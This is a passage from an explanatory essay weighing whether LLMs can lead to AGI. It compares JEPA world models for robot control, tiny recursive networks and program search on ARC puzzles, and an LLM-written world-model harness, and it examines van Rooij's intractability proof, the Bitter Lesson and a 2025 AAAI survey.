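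The team tested the system on two robot arms in labs that were not in the training data, with 20 attempts per task. The table compares it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded human control.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 planner | Octo |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

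For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers also supplied photographs of two intermediate stages, so people did part of the planning. They also tried camera positions by hand until one worked.

A comparison with Cosmos, a model that generates video, bears more directly on step 3. In one of the labs, Cosmos used the same kind of search but needed four minutes to choose each movement and never completed a pick-and-place task. The V-JEPA 2 planner took 16 seconds, even though it tried ten times as many movements, and succeeded in 80% of attempts with the cup and 50% with the box. This is good evidence that predicting representations makes planning faster, but weaker evidence that generating video can't work, because Cosmos had fewer movements to choose from and its makers hadn't designed it to control robots.

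### A larger world model

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, scaled the approach up to 8 billion parameters and trained it on 23 datasets covering 12 kinds of robot. They found that the prediction error $L$ falls with training computation $C$ along a smooth curve:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha - \gamma \ln C}$$

$E$ is the error that would remain no matter how much computation was added, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. A curve fitted to models with up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the two larger models, deviating about a third as much as a simpler curve did. LLM developers rely on similar curves to decide how large a model to train.

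In simulation, the models learned abilities in a definite order. They could move the arm to a target after about $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations of training, avoid an obstacle after between $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$, and push an object toward a target only after about $10^{22}$. The fitted curve also suggests that the models are already close to the minimum error possible with the current data and training method. Training them to predict ten steps ahead instead of two lowered that minimum, so the limit depends partly on the training method.

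Zholus and colleagues then ran the models on a real robot arm, giving them one photograph of the final state and no intermediate ones. They also tested two vision-language-action models, which start from a network trained on images and text and learn to output movements.

| Model | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| π₀-FAST | Text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ | Text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
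| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | Photograph | 67% | 50% | 27% |

The language-based models did best on the hardest task, which we wouldn't expect if language were simply the wrong basis for physical skill. Zholus and colleagues suspect that these models failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in their training data. The researchers also don't treat the scores as directly comparable, because a photograph and a sentence are very different instructions. Neither design was clearly better, and a robot that drops things half the time is still far from general intelligence.

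The existing systems are also much simpler than LeCun's full proposal from 2022. In that proposal, as *VJEPA* (2026) describes it, an agent would predict at several levels, each covering a different span of time, so that it could plan a trip without planning every step. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls planning results so far "promising yet still limited."

LeCun's evidence supports adding a world model to AI for physical work, but it doesn't show that a JEPA has to replace an LLM. Assran and colleagues connected their video encoder to a language model, and the combination answered questions about videos better than other systems with 8 billion parameters. An AGI could use a JEPA to perceive and an LLM to talk and reason.

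### Errors that grow with length

LeCun has also argued that LLMs can't produce long outputs reliably. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, repeat the argument and say that prediction errors grow exponentially with length. If each token has a chance $e$ of being a fatal mistake, the chance that an output of $n$ tokens is correct is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If a language model makes one mistake per 10,000 tokens and any mistake makes the output wrong, an output of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of being correct, and one of 138,000 tokens has a chance of about one in a million. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 tokens on a single ARC puzzle. Longer reasoning has generally raised scores, whereas this calculation implies that reasoning at that length would be useless.

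The formula fails because it treats every mistake as permanent. In a reasoning record in the same report, Claude Opus 4.5 notices that its solution breaks a requirement and decides to look for another arrangement. Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability $e$ at each step and repairs it with probability $c$ at each later step. In the long run, its work is free of mistakes a fraction $c/(c+e)$ of the time. With $e = 0.001$ and $c = 0.01$, that is 91%, regardless of the task's length. Without repairs, the chance of completing 10,000 steps without a mistake is below 0.01%.

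Language models still succeed less often as tasks get longer, as METR's time horizons show, so they don't correct all their errors. But JEPA models also accumulate errors. Assran and colleagues list this as a limit on long-range planning, since each predicted step builds on the last. Zholus and colleagues reduce it by training the model on its own predictions. Accumulating error is therefore a problem for any system that predicts step by step, and it gives no reason to prefer one design over another.

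Goldfeder and colleagues recommend that AI systems learn from unlabeled data, predict representations instead of tokens or pixels, and combine specialized modules. They also want more variety in research, because they think the concentration on LLMs narrows the search for better ideas. They argue against using the same AI to fold proteins and laundry, because a system with limited capacity has to divide it among its tasks, and training on one task can make another worse.

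The advice about variety is sensible whoever is right about LLMs, since nobody knows which design will work best. The case for specialists is less convincing. Goldfeder and colleagues support it by noting that some models already send each input to a specialized subset of their parameters. But many LLMs work this way, so developers can build specialization into a general model.

### Knowledge, verification and program search

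Chollet and three colleagues set out their criticism of reasoning models in *ARC Prize 2025*. They argue that AI can reliably automate a kind of task, without new science, if two conditions hold:

- the training data covers the relevant knowledge
- the system can check its answers and learn from the result

They say that human reasoning depends less on knowledge, and that AGI will need a way to separate reasoning from knowledge. They predict that reasoning models will fail in areas where either condition is missing.

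The claim that language models need checkable answers has held up fairly well. Epoch AI's work trial found that the best models still do worse on open-ended office work than on coding or mathematics. The claim about knowledge is more doubtful, because a few months later LLM-based systems learned the rules of private games that the designers had deliberately made unlike anything familiar. Those games provide feedback by signalling when a player has finished a level, but they were meant to have no overlap with the training data.

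OpenAI may have trained on similar games, but there is no independent measure of how much coverage is "sufficient." If every success counts as proof that the data covered the task, no result could count against the claim. Testing the claim would require measuring how similar a task is to the training data before running the model.

Chollet favors program search as an alternative. For an ARC puzzle, software looks for a program that turns every example input into its output, then runs that program on the new input. The program expresses the rule exactly, so it works on a grid of any size, and a person can read it. The difficulty is that there are so many candidates. With 100 possible operations and ten steps, there are $100^{10}$ programs, or a hundred billion billion. If a neural network narrows each step to three promising operations, only 59,049 remain. Chollet wants a hybrid of this kind,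 in which a network's intuition guides a precise symbolic search.

Several teams have tried alternatives to large models on the ARC puzzles. Case and Danger's solver, described earlier, uses no neural network. CompressARC trains a tiny network from scratch on each puzzle, looking for the shortest description that accounts for the examples. The table also includes the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) and an ordinary small transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs. For comparison, it lists an LLM-based system in which the startup Poetiq has Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its solutions.

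| System | Puzzles | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Case and Danger's program search | ARC-AGI-2, public | 13.33% | $0.000035 per puzzle |
| CompressARC, 76,000 parameters | ARC-AGI-1, public | 20% | 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card |
| TRM, 7 million parameters | ARC-AGI-1, public | 45% | – |
| Small transformer | ARC-AGI-1, public | 44% | $0.67 for everything, including training |
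| Winner of the 2025 contest | ARC-AGI-2, private | 24.03% | $0.20 per puzzle |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 54% | $31 per puzzle |

The costs aren't strictly comparable, because the figures for the contest winner and Gemini 3 Pro leave out the cost of the models' initial training, but the small systems are still very cheap. The contest winner also shows how training can take the place of program search. According to NVIDIA, the team moved all the complex reasoning into making artificial puzzles, so the final models only had to recognize and adapt patterns and didn't need a full program search.

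### What made the very small networks work

TRM attracted attention because it beat many LLMs with less than 0.01% of their parameters. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, designed it to improve an answer repeatedly. The network holds the puzzle, its current answer and working notes stored as numbers. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this up to 16 times. This approach looked like an alternative to reasoning in words, as LLMs do. TRM also solved 87% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles after training on only 1,000.

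Later tests suggest that repeated revision wasn't the main reason for TRM's ARC score. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) examined a public copy of TRM that scored 40%. It already scored 38.25% after the first of its four rounds of internal updates. Voting over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle mattered more, since the score fell to 29.25% without it.

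While TRM trains on a puzzle's examples, it also learns a separate label for that puzzle, which is a list of numbers. When Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced the labels with blank or random ones, the score dropped to zero. They suggest that the model uses the label to retrieve a stored program for that puzzle. TRM has to train on a new puzzle's examples before it can solve the puzzle, but it never receives the answers, so it hasn't memorized them. The original method needs about a hundred times as much training as the ARC contest's time limit allows, according to figures in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025).

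*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by the independent researcher mvakde, then matched TRM with the ordinary transformer in the table, which doesn't revise its answers in this way. Removing the transformer's puzzle labels lowered its score to 24%, and so did encoding grid positions more crudely. mvakde also objects to describing TRM as a model with 7 million parameters, because TRM's labels contain over 100 million more.

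These experiments are good evidence that a system can learn ARC puzzles without an LLM and with very little data, but poor evidence for a particular new design, because the new part of TRM mattered less than the labels and the voting. The small systems also can't do anything else. Pathway's *Introducing BDH-CQ* acknowledges the same limitation in a more recent network, which is specialized for visual puzzles, while the commercial models it competes with are general-purpose. An LLM's cost per puzzle looks less wasteful because the same model can do other work, such as writing a legal brief.

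### When the language model writes the program

An LLM can also do the program search itself. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, give a full account of their ARC-AGI-3 harness, mentioned earlier. It works like this:

1. The LLM writes a program that predicts what each action will do.
2. The harness replays every past move and reports any that the program gets wrong.
3. The LLM searches inside the program for a sequence of moves that reaches a goal.
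4. The agent makes those moves one at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

This is almost the same loop as the V-JEPA 2 planner, which also predicts the results of actions, chooses the best action and checks what happened, but here the world model is code written by an LLM rather than a network trained on video. Zeng and colleagues have shown that an LLM can produce a world model good enough for planning, which counts against the broadest version of LeCun's argument. However, the games have exact rules and a small grid, and nobody could write a comparable program for a task like folding laundry.

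On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% with this harness and 58.7% with Claude Code, which also lets the model run programs and keep notes. To find out which parts of the harness helped, the team removed them one at a time and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games.

| Version | Score |
|---|---:|
| Full harness | 72.9% |
| No replay of past moves | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
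| Rules written in ordinary prose | 58.8% |
| No stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

Writing the rules as code raised the score by 14 points, and checking predictions while acting raised it by even more. This supports Chollet's view that exact programs add something that reasoning in words lacks. In a long exploration game, the program also had about a third as many lines as a prose version of the agent's notes.

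Whether the result is a new design depends on how people define "design", as it did with reasoning models. The network is an ordinary LLM with its parameters frozen, but the complete system contains explicit rules, a search and a check against evidence, which supporters of symbolic AI have long asked for.

An LLM with this harness is better described as the old design with better tools. The harness supplies files, a replay tool and some standard search methods, but the LLM invents the rules, decides what to test and can write its own search. Stronger models also benefit less from the harness. On 21 text games with hidden rules, the harness raised the number GPT-6 Astra solved from 11 to 19 at medium reasoning effort, but only from 19 to 21 at maximum effort. Astra also did almost perfectly on the private ARC-AGI-3 games without this harness. If a hybrid were essential, better reasoning shouldn't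 make up for so much of what the harness adds.

Chollet's argument about efficiency has held up better than the rest of his case. He and his colleagues said in January 2026 that better engineering could close the remaining accuracy gap on the older ARC puzzles, but that closing the efficiency gap would take new ideas. Astra still cost far more per game than ARC Prize's human players. But an expensive AGI would still be an AGI under most definitions, so the efficiency gap is a reason to want a new design but doesn't prove that one is necessary.

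### A proof that learning human behavior is intractable

Van Rooij and five co-authors (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved something much stronger. They imagine an engineer with ideal conditions who tries to produce human-like behavior by machine learning. In plain words, they assume that:

- Human behavior consists of situations, each with a set of appropriate responses.
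- The engineer can collect as many error-free examples as there is time to process.
- The engineer needs a program, no longer than a set limit, that chooses an appropriate response slightly more often than chance.
- The time this takes may grow only at a manageable (polynomial) rate as the situations become longer to describe.

The program has to choose a suitable response only slightly more often than chance. If 5 of 100 possible responses suit a situation, it has to be right slightly more than 5% of the time. Van Rooij and co-authors prove that a method guaranteed to find such a program would also solve a large class of problems, called NP-hard, that nearly all computer scientists believe no efficient method can solve. They conclude that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, and that claims of imminent AGI are false.

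Learning can be hard even when a short, perfect answer exists. For example, a program that encrypts messages with a secret key is short, and anyone can collect millions of messages with their encrypted versions. But finding a program that reproduces the encryption from these examples means breaking the code. Good codes are designed to make that impossible in practice, and no known method can do it.

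Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objects that the proof allows the examples to follow any distribution, including ones as unhelpful as encrypted text, while human behavior is one particular distribution with a lot of structure. For instance, people give similar answers to similar questions. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that it is one of the hard cases. They would also have to account for the patterns that a particular learning system picks up easily, because a method that fails on arbitrary data may do well on data it suits.

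This objection defeats the proof as it stands. The mathematics doesn't depend on the responses being human. If the responses were labels for photographs, the same reasoning would imply that nobody can train a computer to recognize cats, which researchers have been doing for over a decade. LLMs also predict one kind of human behavior, writing, far better than chance.

Van Rooij and co-authors could answer that nobody has proved human behavior is an easy case either. Recognizing cats is much simpler than responding sensibly to every situation, and success with text in familiar contexts may not extend to other situations. That is a fair reason to doubt confident forecasts, but the argument is then no longer a proof of impossibility. It depends on the open question of how much structure human behavior has, which experiments can answer better than complexity theory can.

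The theorem covers every method that learns behavior from examples, whatever network it uses, including a JEPA trained to imitate people. Even a sound version of it therefore wouldn't be a reason to replace LLMs with something else.

### The Bitter Lesson and the limits that LLMs have passed

Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is the most influential argument for staying with simple methods and more computation. Sutton observed that AI researchers repeatedly tried to build their own knowledge into their systems. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation eventually did better. Chess programs won by searching enormous numbers of moves, not by imitating how experts describe their thinking. Much the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

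For AGI, the lesson implies that researchers should not add hand-designed modules just because they resemble human thought. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this, but say that the lesson concerns built-in knowledge and does not weaken the case for specialization. The builders of a protein-folding system may need to know less and less about proteins, but the system can still benefit from working only on proteins.

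The bitter lesson doesn't favor LLMs over every rival. A JEPA also learns from raw data, and Zholus and colleagues found that it improves steadily with more computation. In a 2025 interview, Sutton suggested that LLMs could become another example of the lesson, because they learn from what people have written and might lose to systems that learn from their own experience. The lesson is also a generalization from a few fields, and it can't be used to predict which general method will win.

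People who expect LLMs to succeed can point out that critics have repeatedly named something these systems couldn't do, and the systems have then done it.

| Supposed limit | What happened | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Text can't teach that an object moves with its table | Chatbots answered such questions within about a year | Larger models and training on human feedback |
| LLMs can't work out unfamiliar rules | Reasoning models solved most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | Training on checkable problems, and more computation per answer |
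| Errors ruin long chains of reasoning | Models improved with chains of many thousands of tokens | Training that rewards a correct final answer |
| Reasoning is tied to familiar domains | GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all the private ARC-AGI-3 games | A newer model that could keep its earlier reasoning |

Skepticism about language models was still reasonable a year before Astra's release, but models released over the next year contradicted it. In October 2025, Jolicoeur-Martineau noted that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computation, and concluded that reasoning in words might not be enough.

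The last column shows that most of these gains required a new kind of training or a different way of running the model, so scaling deserves less credit for them. mvakde notes that base models, which answer without reasoning, still score below 10% on ARC-AGI-2, and attributes the progress of reasoning models mainly to training on artificial puzzles. Critics were often right that larger versions of the same models wouldn't be enough, but they were wrong to assume that the solution would have to replace the LLM.

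The record is also a biased sample. It can't include limits that LLMs still have, and three of its four rows concern problems whose answers a computer can check, which are the easiest to train for. The record is a good reason to doubt the next claim that an LLM will never solve a particular puzzle, but a weaker reason to expect that LLMs will edit video well or control a robot that can do the laundry.

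The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics, for a report published in March 2025. When asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely."

The respondents were self-selected, and people who work on other methods have some stake in scaling not being enough. The question also didn't define a current approach. The first reasoning models were only a few months old, so one respondent might have included them while another considered only larger base models. A skeptical respondent could regard everything in the last column of the table as the new ideas they were waiting for. The 76% is therefore evidence of widespread doubt in early 2025 about scaling alone, but it doesn't show how many of these researchers thought an AGI would have to be built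 without an LLM.
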